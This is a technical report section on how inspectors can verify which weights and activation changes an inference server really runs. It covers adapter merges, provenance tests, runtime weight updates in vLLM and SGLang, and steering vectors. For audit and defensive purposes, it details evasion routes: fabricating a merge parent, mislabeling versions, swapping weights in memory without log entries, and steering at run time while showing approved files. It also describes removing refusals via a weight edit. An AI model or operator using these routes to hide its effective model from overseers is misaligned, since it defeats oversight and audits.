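Most serving engines keep adapters separate from the base model so that they can batch requests for different adapters together, as Tran and Yu explain in *EpiLoRA* (2026). The dLoRA system switches between separate and merged adapters. Wu, Zhu and colleagues found in *dLoRA* (2024) that the separate adapter calculation took 38.9 per cent as long as the base calculation. Merging avoids this extra time, which is worthwhile when most requests need the same adapter.

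Before each round of processing, dLoRA finds the adapter with the most waiting requests. It divides the number of those requests it could process in one batch by the size of the ordinary first-come, first-served batch. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, dLoRA adds that adapter's BA to the base weights and serves only that adapter's users. When the ratio falls below a second threshold, it subtracts BA and returns to mixed batches. The system adjusts both thresholds as traffic changes, and a credit scheme stops other users from waiting indefinitely.

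Changing the weights this way creates no new file, so a log of load events doesn't record it. Ordinary user traffic triggers the change, and the operator may not know when it happened. In an experiment with eight adapters on one GPU, the weights in memory could legitimately be in any of nine states: the plain base, or the base with one of the eight adapters merged in.

Subtracting a merged adapter may not restore the original bits, because of rounding. BF16 numbers are 1/256 apart just below 1 and 1/128 apart just above it. Suppose a weight is 255/256 and the server adds 0.007 to merge an adapter. The exact sum is about 1.0031, which rounds to 1. Subtracting 0.007 then gives 0.993, which rounds to 254/256. A server that removes adapters by subtraction can therefore end up with weights that match no known file, without any tampering. An inspector who finds such a mismatch should ask whether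 the server restores the base from a clean copy or by subtraction.

VaLoRA complicates snapshots further with a mixed mode. While one adapter is folded into the weights, the server can answer a request for a second adapter by subtracting the first one's contribution during the calculation and adding the second's:

output = input × (W_merged − ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)

The weights in memory include adapter 1, but the effective model for that request is the base plus adapter 2, so an inspector with a perfect copy of the weights would identify the wrong model.

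The scheduler is a better source of evidence. dLoRA's algorithm tracks whether the weights are merged and which adapter is involved. Logging both at every switch, along with the adapter's hash, would show which state the weights were in. The log would still need to record which adapter each request used, because of modes like VaLoRA's.

### Checking a declared recipe

The most direct way to establish a merged file's origin is to ask the operator for the recipe and repeat it. mergekit, a widely used merging tool, already takes its instructions from a short configuration file. A recipe for the earlier example needs a little more:

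```
output:    sha256:c70e...158a
method:    weighted average
parent P:  sha256:3b91...07fd   weight 0.5
parent Q:  sha256:e4d7...b26c   weight 0.5
format:    BF16, round to nearest
software:  name, version and hash of the merging code
```

The verifier obtains both parents, runs the same code and hashes the result. If the hash matches the file's, the recipe produces the file, whether or not the operator is honest. Some methods, such as DARE, discard weight changes at random, so their recipes must include the random seed.

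Low-precision formats make an exact match harder. Li, Wang and colleagues compared the outputs of several tools that convert weights to NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, and no two agreed bit for bit. A verifier who uses a different tool from the operator should therefore expect a mismatch even when the operator's stated recipe is accurate. The verifier can compare the two files number by number to see whether they differ only by small rounding errors, but must still decide how much difference to accept.

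A matching recipe also proves little unless the verifier knows where the parent models came from. Suppose an operator has secretly trained a model M and wants to pass it off as a merge of the well-known model Q and a harmless model. The operator can calculate a fake parent, 2M − Q, and declare M to be the equal average of the two. If one weight is 5.0 in M and 2.2 in Q, the fake parent's weight is 7.8, and the average of 7.8 and 2.2 is 5.0. The recipe reproduces M exactly, apart from rounding, which the operator can adjust for. The verifier therefore has to trace every parent to a model with a known history, or test it independently. Even if hardware attested to the merge as it happened, the verifier would still have to check the input models in the same way.

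Honest operators can get the parents wrong too. In the ICML workshop audit, Aharon and colleagues checked that each public adapter's configuration named the exact base model intended and that the total size of its weight change exceeded a minimum. Two of their original candidates for Llama-3.1 failed. One was a "code" adapter whose weight change was so close to zero that it did almost nothing. The other's public page described it as compatible with Llama-3.1, but its configuration file named Llama-3.

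These adapters inflated the measured loss of the base model's existing ability after merging, which researchers use to compare merging methods. A full-strength merge of four adapters lost 21.7 percentage points on GSM8K when the set included both faulty ones, and 9.2 points when two sound adapters replaced them. The paper puts the inflation at about 10 points, and nearly all of it came from the adapter for the wrong base. Adding that adapter to the four sound ones reduced accuracy from 61.5 to 38.1 per cent, while adding the near-zero one reduced it by only 0.3 points.

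The paper also sampled 80 adapters from Hugging Face search results for two base models, and only six passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base from the one under test, but many of those may work well on the base they name. The sample therefore shows how often a user who relies on search results would pick an unsuitable adapter, not how many public adapters are defective.

A brief run of the model can miss problems that the configuration reveals. On ten short prompts, the wrong-base adapter changed the model's predictions about as much as legitimate adapters did, and the damage appeared only on the full mathematics test. The near-zero adapter was easy to detect with the short prompts because the model's outputs did not change. However, the uploader supplies the configuration and could edit it to disguise an adapter.

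### Testing where the weights came from

Without a reliable recipe, a verifier can look for evidence of ancestry in the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models began from separate random starting points. A model's layers contain thousands of hidden units whose order is arbitrary, because shuffling them consistently leaves the outputs unchanged. Fine-tuning normally preserves the order, so unit 500 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 500 in its ancestor. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions.

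For independent models, every order is equally likely, so the test can calculate an exact p-value, the probability of such a close alignment by chance. The verifier sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a threshold. At 0.001, one independent pair in a thousand would be wrongly flagged as related. Among 210 pairs of models, the test identified all 69 related pairs, including some with a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

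Shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats this version. A second version realigns the units first and withstands that attack, but its p-values are no longer exact. Both versions also give a positive result for two fine-tuned models with a common ancestor, so that result doesn't show which model came first.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to work out which of two models is the parent. The changes from a parent to two of its children usually point in unrelated directions. The changes from one child to the parent and to the other child overlap, because both undo the first child's own training. If the two children's changes are equal in size and unrelated, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0 from the parent and about 0.71 from the child. The test identifies the model with the lower score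 as the parent. It was right in 95.3 per cent of decisions across 176 language-model checkpoints, judged against the family relationships that uploaders had declared.

Those checkpoints were fine-tuned models, and the rule can fail on merges. Suppose a merge is the exact average of P and Q, and Q is used as the third model. From the merge, P and Q lie in opposite directions, so the score is −1. From P, the merge and Q lie in the same direction, so the score is 1. The rule would therefore identify the merge as P's parent. A verifier shouldn't rely on this test alone to date a suspected merge.

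Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, address merges directly by recovering the proportions. In the two-by-two example, the equal average differs from the base by 0.3 at the top left and 0.2 at the top right. If p and q are the unknown shares of P's and Q's changes, then

0.4p + 0.2q = 0.3

−0.2p + 0.6q = 0.2

The solution is p = q = 0.5, which also fits the two bottom positions. Their tool does the same with about half a million sampled weights for each type of matrix, choosing the shares that give the smallest overall error. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of all 15 gigabytes.

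The tool recovered shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 for Monarch-7B, a merge whose creator published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, but it labelled the result ambiguous. The tool labels a model a merge only if a mixture of parents removes at least 30 per cent of the error left by the best single parent, because an ordinary fine-tuned relative can reach about 25 per cent by chance. Monarch-7B reached 21.9 per cent, partly because its creator used a merging method that randomly drops some weight changes.

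The tool must also identify parents reliably for its proportions to be meaningful. In a test on real models, it found the right parent for all 13 derived models and wrongly flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs. These samples are small. Even if the cases were independent, the results would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 3 per cent and a true miss rate of about 20 per cent.

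The list of candidates is a bigger limitation for an overseer. If the true parent is missing from it, the calculation spreads the parent's share among more distant relatives, and in one case it assigned 0.44 to a grandparent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for narrowing a long list. The method tests whether any candidate is unusually close to the model in question, sets the closest one aside as a likely source, and repeats the test on the rest. It suits merges because it can return several sources.

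A verifier who can only send prompts has to rely on weaker tests. Li, Zeng and colleagues also ran an earlier test by Nikolic and colleagues, which compares models' outputs. It wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs as related and missed 14 of 160 descendants, or about 9 per cent. A positive result from such a test is strong evidence that two models are related, but a negative result is a poor basis for clearing an operator.

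None of the weight tests can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, because the two models share no weights. But distillation requires a training run, so compute records may reveal it, though they would miss a merge.

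## Tracking weights replaced while a server runs

A merge made on disk leaves a checkpoint that an overseer can hash, but a runtime weight update overwrites weights already in accelerator memory, often with values that nobody has saved as a complete file. Operators do this mostly during training, when one server can run hundreds of different models after a single load event as its weights are replaced.

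### Why the weights keep changing

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers to practice problems, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trainer and the answer generator are usually separate programs because specialised engines generate answers up to 12 times faster than general training software, according to Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*.

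Each program holds its own copy of the weights, so every training step leaves the engine's copy out of date. Answers from an old copy are less useful for improving the current model, so the trainer sends new weights after each step or every few steps. Miahi and Belilovsky's test runs lasted 400 steps. A server that received an update after every step of such a run would replace its weights 400 times after the load recorded in its load-event log.

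Public services can be part of a similar loop. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on users' reactions to the current version. Cursor checks each new version on its test suites and can release one as often as every five hours. An auditor's report on Monday's model could be several versions out of date by Wednesday, whether the new weights arrive through a server restart or an update in memory.

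### How vLLM replaces weights

Every training framework used to write its own code for sending weights to vLLM. Hao, Hegde and colleagues, in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, present a standard replacement with four phases:

1. **Initialize** sets up a communication channel between the trainer and the engine's workers. This happens once, before training begins.
2. **Start** prepares the workers to receive weights.
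3. **Update** transfers the weights, in one call or several.
4. **Finish** does any remaining processing, such as quantizing the new weights.

On a server that a trainer controls over HTTP, one round produces calls like these:

```
POST /pause
POST /start_weight_update
POST /update_weights            (one or more times)
POST /finish_weight_update      (may include a version label)
POST /resume
```

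These calls carry instructions and descriptions of the tensors. The weights themselves usually travel by another route, which vLLM's *Weight Transfer* calls a backend.

| Backend | How the weights reach the engine |
|---|---|
| `nccl` | The trainer broadcasts them from its accelerators to the engine's, using NVIDIA's communication library |
| `ipc` | The trainer and engine share an accelerator, and the trainer passes a reference to its memory |
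| `sparse_nccl` | The trainer broadcasts only the weights that changed |
| `sharded_rdt` | Each worker fetches only the part of the model it needs |
| `nccl_m2n` | The transfer rearranges weights that the trainer and engine divide differently among their accelerators |
| `ModelExpress` | The engine installs a published version, which may come from files in object storage |

The first five can work without writing a model file. A log that records only file loads would therefore show only the starting model.

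Even the first entry in a log can mislead if it is based on the launch command, because the command may name a model whose weights the server never read from disk. In one example, vLLM launches a server under the name `facebook/opt-125m` with `--load-format dummy`, which fills the model with placeholder weights. The server produces nonsense until a trainer on the same GPU supplies the real weights through shared memory. SGLang has an option with a similar effect, which makes it wait for a separate process to send the weights before reporting that it is ready.

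Restarting the engine doesn't guarantee a fresh load from disk either. LMSYS, the research organisation that hosts SGLang, has published two ways to avoid that load. In the first (LMSYS, 2025), a new server copies its weights directly from the GPUs of a running server. In the second, described in *Fast Engine Recovery* (LMSYS, 2026), a background process keeps the weights in GPU memory when the engine crashes and connects them to the next engine. This second method cut weight loading for a trillion-parameter model from about 495 seconds to 0.63. An inspector who asks for a restart to restore the approved checkpoint should first check for both mechanisms.

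### Speed and scale

The `sharded_rdt` backend gives each worker only the slices of the model it needs, whereas an ordinary broadcast sends every worker the whole model. When the engine starts, each worker does a trial load with an empty tensor that records how vLLM would slice and rearrange the weights. The trainer later repeats those operations on the real weights, and each worker fetches its own slices.

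Hao, Hegde and colleagues report in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* that this reduced the time to update the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 64.72 seconds to 3.49. An update of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, took 7.53 seconds across 48 machines with eight H100 GPUs each. It moved 7.9 terabytes because the 16 machines generating answers held four copies of the two-terabyte model.

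SGLang reaches similar speeds by a different method. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* reports cutting the time to update an 8-bit version of Kimi K2 from 53 seconds to 7.2 seconds. Sending the weights through disk takes several minutes. The trainer uses remote direct memory access (RDMA) to write directly into the memory of the receiving GPUs, and the receiving machine's processor takes no active part in the transfer. Monitoring software on that processor could detect the calls that pause and resume the engine without detecting the new weights.

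Frequent updates also make the random memory snapshots that Shavit proposed less effective. Suppose 16 machines with eight chips each generate answers, and each set of weights lasts ten minutes. At Shavit's example rate of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the chance that at least one of the 128 chips logs a particular version is 1 − e^(−0.089), or about 8.5 per cent.

### Patches that change a few weights

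In the format the engine uses, most weights don't change from one training step to the next. The trainer keeps a precise 32-bit copy and rounds it to BF16 for the engine, which hides very small updates, as it did when merging the Nemotron adapter. A typical weight of 0.019 has to change by about 0.000074 before its rounded value changes. A common learning rate for this kind of training produces updates of about 0.000003, so that would take roughly 25 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of weights stayed identical at each step in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

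The trainer can therefore send a sparse patch, which lists the positions of the changed weights and their new values. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 1 per cent is 70 million weights. At four bytes for each position and two for each value, that comes to 420 MB. Miahi and Belilovsky's encoding reduces it to 140 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full model. The patch contains new values rather than differences, so the engine ends up with exactly the trainer's BF16 weights. An overseer who looks only for model-sized network transfers would miss an update this small.

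In the `sparse_nccl` backend, vLLM receives a patch with each tensor's name, shape, positions and new values, and writes the values into the live model. The "start" phase does nothing because the engine doesn't need to reload any layers. The code checks the patch's form, for instance that it has as many values as positions, but not who produced it or why. The patch doesn't include a hash of the resulting model.

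Some systems send patches as files, which gives an inspector more to examine. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer uploaded compressed differences of a few gigabytes to shared storage after every step. Clusters in the United States and Europe each downloaded them and rebuilt the trillion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes an open-source version that saves a full checkpoint every ten updates by default and patches in between. To reconstruct version 17, a verifier would take the full checkpoint for version 10 and apply patches 11 to 17 in order. A log of the files read would list every patch, but no single entry would identify the whole model. NVIDIA's *Remote Sparse-Delta vLLM Refit* describes a similar method that can also use shared storage.

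The frameworks also differ in what they check after a transfer. verl's *Delta Weight Sync* verifies a checksum on each batch of changes as it arrives. This detects damage in transit but gives little evidence of whether the engine had the right weights beforehand. vLLM's *Delta Weight Sync*, a guide for the vime training framework, describes a stronger design. Each patch includes the version it applies to and a checksum for every tensor as it should be after the change. The receiving machine rejects out-of-order patches and reports an error if any checksum differs.

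This is close to what an overseer needs, but vime currently disables the feature and keeps the code for reference. The default checksum also protects only against accidents. An overseer who distrusts the operator would need the cryptographic option, BLAKE3, because an attacker may be able to construct two different tensors with the same non-cryptographic checksum. Even with BLAKE3, the check covers a checkpoint on the machine's disk, which the engine reads afterwards, so it doesn't directly test the weights in memory.

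### Version labels

vLLM can attach a version label to its current weights. The trainer may supply one in the call to `/finish_weight_update`, and anyone with access can read the latest label from `/weight_info`. Another endpoint, `/update_weight_version`, changes the label without changing any weights.

The separate endpoint has a legitimate use. In vLLM's worked example *RLHF Async New APIs*, the trainer sends new weights and then labels them "v2" in a second call. LMSYS's fast update procedure for SGLang also sets the label in a separate step. But if the second call fails, the new weights run under the old label. An operator could also give unapproved weights an approved version's label, or give the same label to two servers with different weights. In SGLang, labels are optional and empty by default.

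A label therefore helps match outputs to an operator's own records, but it can't prove which weights produced them. A label that is a hash of the weights would be easier to check, since a verifier could compare it with a hash computed independently, although the server would still accept a false hash.

Labels also need to apply to individual servers. Hao and colleagues simulated failures by shutting down one of four inference servers during training. The other three continued, and the failed server received the latest weights at the first update after it returned. A record that lists one version for the whole cluster would not show that a server had missed several updates.

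### Answers that span two versions

vLLM has three pause modes for handling answers that are unfinished when a trainer updates the engine's weights. "Abort" cancels the answers, and "wait" lets them finish before the update. "Keep" stops them partway, preserves the tokens generated so far, and continues them after the update. "Keep" avoids wasting work or waiting for the slowest answer, but an answer can begin under one set of weights and end under another. Cursor used this kind of update when training Composer 2, so that the later parts of long coding sessions came from more recent weights.

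vLLM's example shows how to find the change. It sends 13 prompts to Qwen3-1.7B-Base and pauses once any answer reaches ten tokens. It then replaces the weights with those of Qwen3-1.7B, a further-trained version of the same model, and resumes. Each output has a `weight_versions` field that gives the token at which each version began. For an answer of 110 tokens, the information might look like this:

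```
start 0     version v1
start 10    version v2
```

The example then tests the second part of each answer by starting a fresh server with the new model, supplying the prompt and the tokens from before the change, and comparing the server's output with that part. On NVIDIA hardware, every token must match, which is possible because the example uses a setting that keeps the number of simultaneous requests from affecting the results. On AMD hardware, where that setting is incomplete, the example accepts a 90 per cent pass rate.

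A missing or false label makes the boundary wrong. The continuation also depends on the key-value cache, which vLLM lets users keep or discard when they change the weights. If they discard it, the new model reprocesses the earlier tokens before continuing. If they keep it, the new model builds on the old model's results, and the continuation may differ from what either model would produce alone. SGLang's `in_place` pause mode uses the existing cache and prevents anyone from clearing it, while its `retract` mode allows the engine to recompute it. A record of an answer that spans two versions should therefore include both versions, the token where the second begins, and what happened to the cache.

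### Half-finished updates

vLLM documents a failure that can leave a server with an incomplete update. If a call to `/update_weights` fails, the model remains partway through reloading and the server rejects the "finish" call. The `/health` endpoint still returns 200, the standard HTTP code for success. Monitoring software that checks only this endpoint will report a working server.

The version label does not reveal a failed update, because `/weight_info` returns the latest committed version and a failed update is never committed. vLLM's instructions are to repeat the whole update sequence before generating again. A log should therefore record when each update started and whether it finished. Any answer generated between a failed update and a successful repeat can't be reliably matched to the old or new checkpoint, even if both are on file.

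When an update from disk fails, SGLang's separate engine for image and video models instead reloads the original weights for every component it had already changed. If that reload also fails, the engine raises an error so that the operator knows the model is inconsistent.

### Edited facts, generated adapters and learning during use

Training is not the only source of new weights. A developer can also calculate a small change that makes a model give a different answer about a particular fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat a weight matrix in the middle of the model as a memory that turns a key k, a pattern of activations representing a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, into a value that holds facts about it. To make the matrix produce a new value v for that key, ROME calculates

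W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the effect on other subjects. The change has rank one, so two lists of 4,096 numbers completely describe the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents the method's successor, MEMIT, which spreads changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

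Later methods are designed to do more to leave everything else unchanged. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) restricts each edit to directions that have no effect on a chosen set of existing knowledge. An inspector's test questions are likely to miss such an edit unless one concerns the altered fact. vLLM's sparse patches could deliver an edit to a running server, and their format does not distinguish it from a training update.

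A second kind of change comes from a network that generates adapters. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to read a description of a task and produce the A and B matrices of an adapter for it in one pass. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) generates an adapter from a document, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. A server that used these methods could create a new adapter for every user and delete it afterwards without saving a file. The record would need either a hash of each generated adapter, or hashes of the generating network and its input along with the settings that make the result repeatable.

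Other models update their weights while in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that keeps training on a long prompt as it reads, storing information from the prompt in some of its weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model on a single hard problem while it tries to solve it.

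The records a verifier needs depend on how long the weight changes last. If the server discards the changes after each request, a verifier can in principle reconstruct the weights at any point from the starting weights, the learning procedure, its random seed and the full input. If changes carry over to later requests, the weights depend on everything the server has learned since it started. A verifier would then need either the whole history in order or regular saved copies of the weights.

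### An inspection procedure for runtime updates

These steps assume a cooperative operator, and an inspector who can look at the running processes and pause a server.

1. **Separate training-linked servers from public ones.** List which trainers can reach each server, and when. Machines can change roles: Cursor automatically moved GPUs into an evaluation service during training and sent them the weights to be tested. On a training server, hundreds of updates are normal, and the inspector should ask for an ordered history. On a public server, every update should correspond to a release that the operator can name.

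2. **Check which update interfaces are enabled.** vLLM's HTTP update endpoints require `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1`. vLLM warns that the endpoints this setting enables should never be available in production. They include `/collective_rpc`, which can run arbitrary methods inside the engine. An API key is not enough protection, because vLLM leaves many sensitive endpoints on the same server without authentication. The inspector should try to reach the endpoints from the public network.

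Turning development mode off closes only the HTTP route, so a program that uses vLLM as a library can still call the same update functions directly. The inspector should also look for `--worker-extension-cls`, which adds custom code to the workers. Hugging Face's example uses this flag to add code that fetches weights from shared storage, although the launch command names `nccl` as the backend. On SGLang, the endpoints to look for begin with `/update_weights_from_`.

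3. **Compare the calls with the labels.** A start without a successful finish suggests a failed update. A label that changes with no update nearby needs an explanation, as does an update that leaves the label unchanged.

4. **Hash the weights in memory before and after.** On GitHub, zhaochenyang20, in *Refactor Refit Unit Tests with SHA256 Verification*, proposed this as a test that SGLang's update methods leave exactly the intended weights. The hashes will generally not match those of the checkpoint files, because vLLM combines some tensors, divides them among accelerators and may quantize them. A practical reference is a second server that loads the declared checkpoint with the same software, hardware and settings.

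Two matching hashes don't rule out a temporary change between them. verl's developers altered a model with one patch, restored it with another, and got exactly the same outputs as before. An operator could do the same between two inspections, so the inspector should take hashes at random times, including while the server is handling real requests.

5. **Compare outputs on fixed prompts.** vLLM offers a tool that sends a checkpoint to a running server and compares its outputs and its GSM8K score before and after. For an inspection, the prompts, generation settings and batch conditions should stay the same each time. It also helps to compare the probabilities of possible next tokens, since a small update can shift these without changing the chosen words. If the setup is fully repeatable, any difference shows that something in the effective model has changed. Identical results are weaker evidence,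 because the prompts may not touch the behaviour that an update altered.

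## Detecting steering vectors and other changes to activations

A server's answers can change even when every weight in memory matches the approved checkpoint, because software can alter the activations as the model runs, usually by adding a steering vector.

### Making and applying a steering vector

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which the next layer takes as its input. Steering changes this list directly. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, follow a common recipe. They write 100 pairs of texts, each with one example of the behaviour they want and one of its opposite, such as a cheerful and a gloomy sentence. They run the model on every text, record the activations at a chosen layer for the last token, and average the two groups separately. The steering vector is the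 difference:

v = average(cheerful) − average(gloomy)

During generation, the software replaces the activations h at that layer with

h′ = h + c·v

where c sets the strength. A negative c pushes the model towards gloomy text instead.

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, with averages of (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for cheerful texts and (1.0, 0.5, 1.4) for gloomy ones. Then v, the difference between the averages, is (1.0, 0, −0.4). With c = 2, steering changes a token's activations from (0.3, 0.7, 0.9) to (2.3, 0.7, 0.1).

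A steering vector for a real model has one number for each dimension of the residual stream. With a hidden size of 4,096 and two bytes per number, it takes up 8,192 bytes, one thirty-second of the size of the rank-16 adapter for a single matrix described earlier. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) estimates that adding the vector increases the arithmetic of Llama 2 7B, which has this hidden size, by about 0.00003 per cent, so an overseer who counts operations won't notice it.

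### How a vector reaches a server

vLLM-Lens is a plug-in for vLLM, published by the UK government, that lets researchers read and change activations. Users send the steering vector as part of an ordinary request. Simplified and with invented values, the relevant part looks like this:

```
"extra_args": {
  "apply_steering_vectors": [{
    "activations":      [0.013, -0.002, ...],
    "layer_indices":    [14],
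    "scale":            2.0,
    "norm_match":       false,
    "position_indices": [57]
  }]
}
```

The plug-in's package page, *vLLM-lens*, explains what happens next:

1. The plug-in intercepts the request and takes out the vector.
2. If it hasn't already done so, it adds code to vLLM's workers and installs hooks. A hook is a function that PyTorch, the library underneath the engine, calls each time a particular part of the model runs.
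3. It sends the vector to the workers. When several accelerators share each layer, all of them apply it.
4. In each forward pass, the hook looks up which tokens in the batch belong to which request, and adds the vector only to the tokens of the request that asked for it.

If tokens 0 to 99 in a batch come from one user and tokens 100 to 179 come from another who asked for steering, the hook changes activations only for the second user's tokens. The weights don't change, and the load-event log gets no new entry. The second user's request can also name a LoRA adapter, in which case the answer depends on both the adapter and the steering.

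*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering tool, also built on vLLM, that wraps each of the model's layers in extra code as the model loads. It can limit steering to chosen tokens or positions, and can apply several vectors at once, with rules for resolving conflicts between them. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, steering every layer reduced throughput on long answers by 6.5 per cent. The test vectors contained only zeros, so the steering code ran without affecting the answers. An inspector who finds steering software, or the slowdown it causes, therefore still has to find out whether the steering changed the model's answers.

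IBM's vLLM Hook reads the steering method, strength, layers and location of the vector from a configuration file, and individual requests can override these settings. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the plug-in now builds steering into the engine's CUDA graphs by default. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the engine replays without rerunning the original Python code. The plug-in can use ordinary PyTorch hooks instead, but only when the engine isn't using these graphs. In a demonstration of the earlier version, run times with and without steering were within 2 per cent of each other (Ko and Chen, 2026, *vLLM.hook*).

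### What the engines support themselves

As of November 2026, vLLM has no built-in steering. It lets users apply adapters but not modify activations, and Ko, Fang and colleagues give this as the reason for their plug-in.

SGLang's *Model Hooks* describes a launch setting that attaches PyTorch hooks to chosen parts of the model, where they run on every forward pass. The documentation suggests using the hooks for logging and debugging, but a PyTorch hook can also replace the output of the part it is attached to, so an operator could use the setting to steer the model.

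llama.cpp, an engine popular for running models on personal computers, has built-in steering. Its manual page, which Debian distributes, lists launch options for the vector's file, its strength and the range of layers. The engine calls these files control vectors.

At least one commercial server also includes steering. With Aleph Alpha's *Steering*, users supply positive and negative examples of a style, and the server computes a steering vector from them. The feature is on by default for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same examples can be used with several models but will generally give a different vector for each, so identifying the change requires a record of the examples, the model and the strength, not just the concept's name.

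| Software | Where someone sets the steering | How it changes activations |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Request field | PyTorch hooks, installed at first use |
| EasySteer | Request settings | Wrappers around layers, added at load |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Configuration file or request | CUDA graphs by default, PyTorch hooks optionally |
| SGLang | Launch setting | PyTorch hooks, attached at start-up |
| llama.cpp | Launch options | Built in |
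| Aleph Alpha | Examples, then a concept in the request | Built in |

### A constant vector is a bias term

A typical layer ends by multiplying some activations z by a weight matrix W, adding a fixed list of numbers b (the bias), and adding the result to the residual stream r:

h = r + Wz + b

Steering the output of this layer gives

h + c·v = r + Wz + (b + c·v)

The right-hand side is the same layer with a new bias, b′ = b + c·v. If c and v are the same for every token, b′ is a fixed list of numbers that an operator can save in a checkpoint. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to put steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight edits into one formula. Some models, including the standard Llama models, have no bias at this point, so b is zero and the operator has to add a new tensor to the checkpoint and make the model's code use it.

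An operator can therefore produce the same behaviour in two ways, only one of which changes the hash in the load-event log. If the operator saves b′ in the checkpoint, the file's hash changes and the log records the new hash. If the operator instead loads the approved checkpoint and adds c·v at run time, the log records the approved hash. The two calculations are the same apart from small rounding differences caused by the order of the additions.

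Some steering that depends on the activations can go into the weights too. Suppose the software measures how far h already points in a direction d of length 1, and amplifies that part:

h′ = h + a·d(dᵀh)

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream from W to W + a·d(dᵀW) has the same effect as steering activations along the direction d. Using this method with a strength chosen for each layer, they shortened five models' answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 60.7. Reversing the sign of *a* suppresses a behaviour, and doing this with the refusal direction cut the models' average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. Glass and colleagues wrote these changes into the weights, but an operator could make the same changes at run time and still show an inspector the original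 files.

A steering vector is equivalent to a bias only when the software adds the same vector at every token. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds it only at the last token of the prompt. The `norm_match` option in vLLM-Lens would also break the equivalence if, as its name suggests, it rescales the vector to suit each token's activations.

A rank-1 LoRA adapter is a borderline case between a weight change and a steering vector. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that it always adds the same direction, but by an amount that depends on the input. The adapter is a steering vector whose strength varies, so it can be stored in a weight matrix but not in a bias.

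| Change | Equivalent stored weights |
|---|---|
| Same vector at every token | A bias term |
| Amplifying or suppressing a direction in proportion to h | Changed weight matrices |
| Different constant vectors for different requests | A separate checkpoint for each vector |
| Vector at one token position, or only after a trigger | Generally none without changing the model's code |

A server that lets each user supply a constant vector is therefore equivalent to a server with one checkpoint per vector. A file of weights can't describe the change in the last row, so the record has to include the rule that decides when steering applies.

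### How well steering works

Steering can match the effect of a training run. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one constant vector per layer while leaving the weights unchanged. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.0 to 87.2 per cent, the same as training all the weights. The vectors contain 4,096 numbers for each of 32 layers and take up 256 KiB, compared with about 16 GB for the model. Across other combinations of model and test, results ranged from 6.9 points below full training to 7.9 points above. An evaluation of the approved checkpoint could therefore understate the steered model's accuracy by more than 20 points.

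Most tests of steering use questions with short, checkable answers. Braun and colleagues instead tested steering in 13 models as they summarized conversations, news and scientific papers. Steering reliably changed the topic, sentiment and reading level of the summaries. It generally produced toxic text only at steering strengths above 2, probably because the models' safety training counteracted it.

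At high steering strengths, the summaries first included made-up facts that suited the steering, then began repeating words associated with it. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their summaries got worse. Xu, Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off between strength and text quality for LoRA and direct weight edits, so poor text doesn't show which method an operator used.

Prompting did less damage than steering but gave weaker control in small models, and combining the two worked best. In Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by the same amount as steering at 0.5 with a matching prompt. In Llama 3B, the combination produced toxic text at moderate strengths that had little effect without the prompt. An inspector who looks only for garbled or repetitive answers would therefore miss the more useful kinds of steering. Testing a vector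 with neutral prompts can also understate its effect with the operator's own prompts.

Finding an edit in the weights is also weak evidence about behaviour. After Glass and colleagues trained their refusal-suppressed models on ordinary instruction data, the average refusal rate recovered from 6 to 61 per cent, even though the original edit remained almost entirely intact.

### Where the effective model ends

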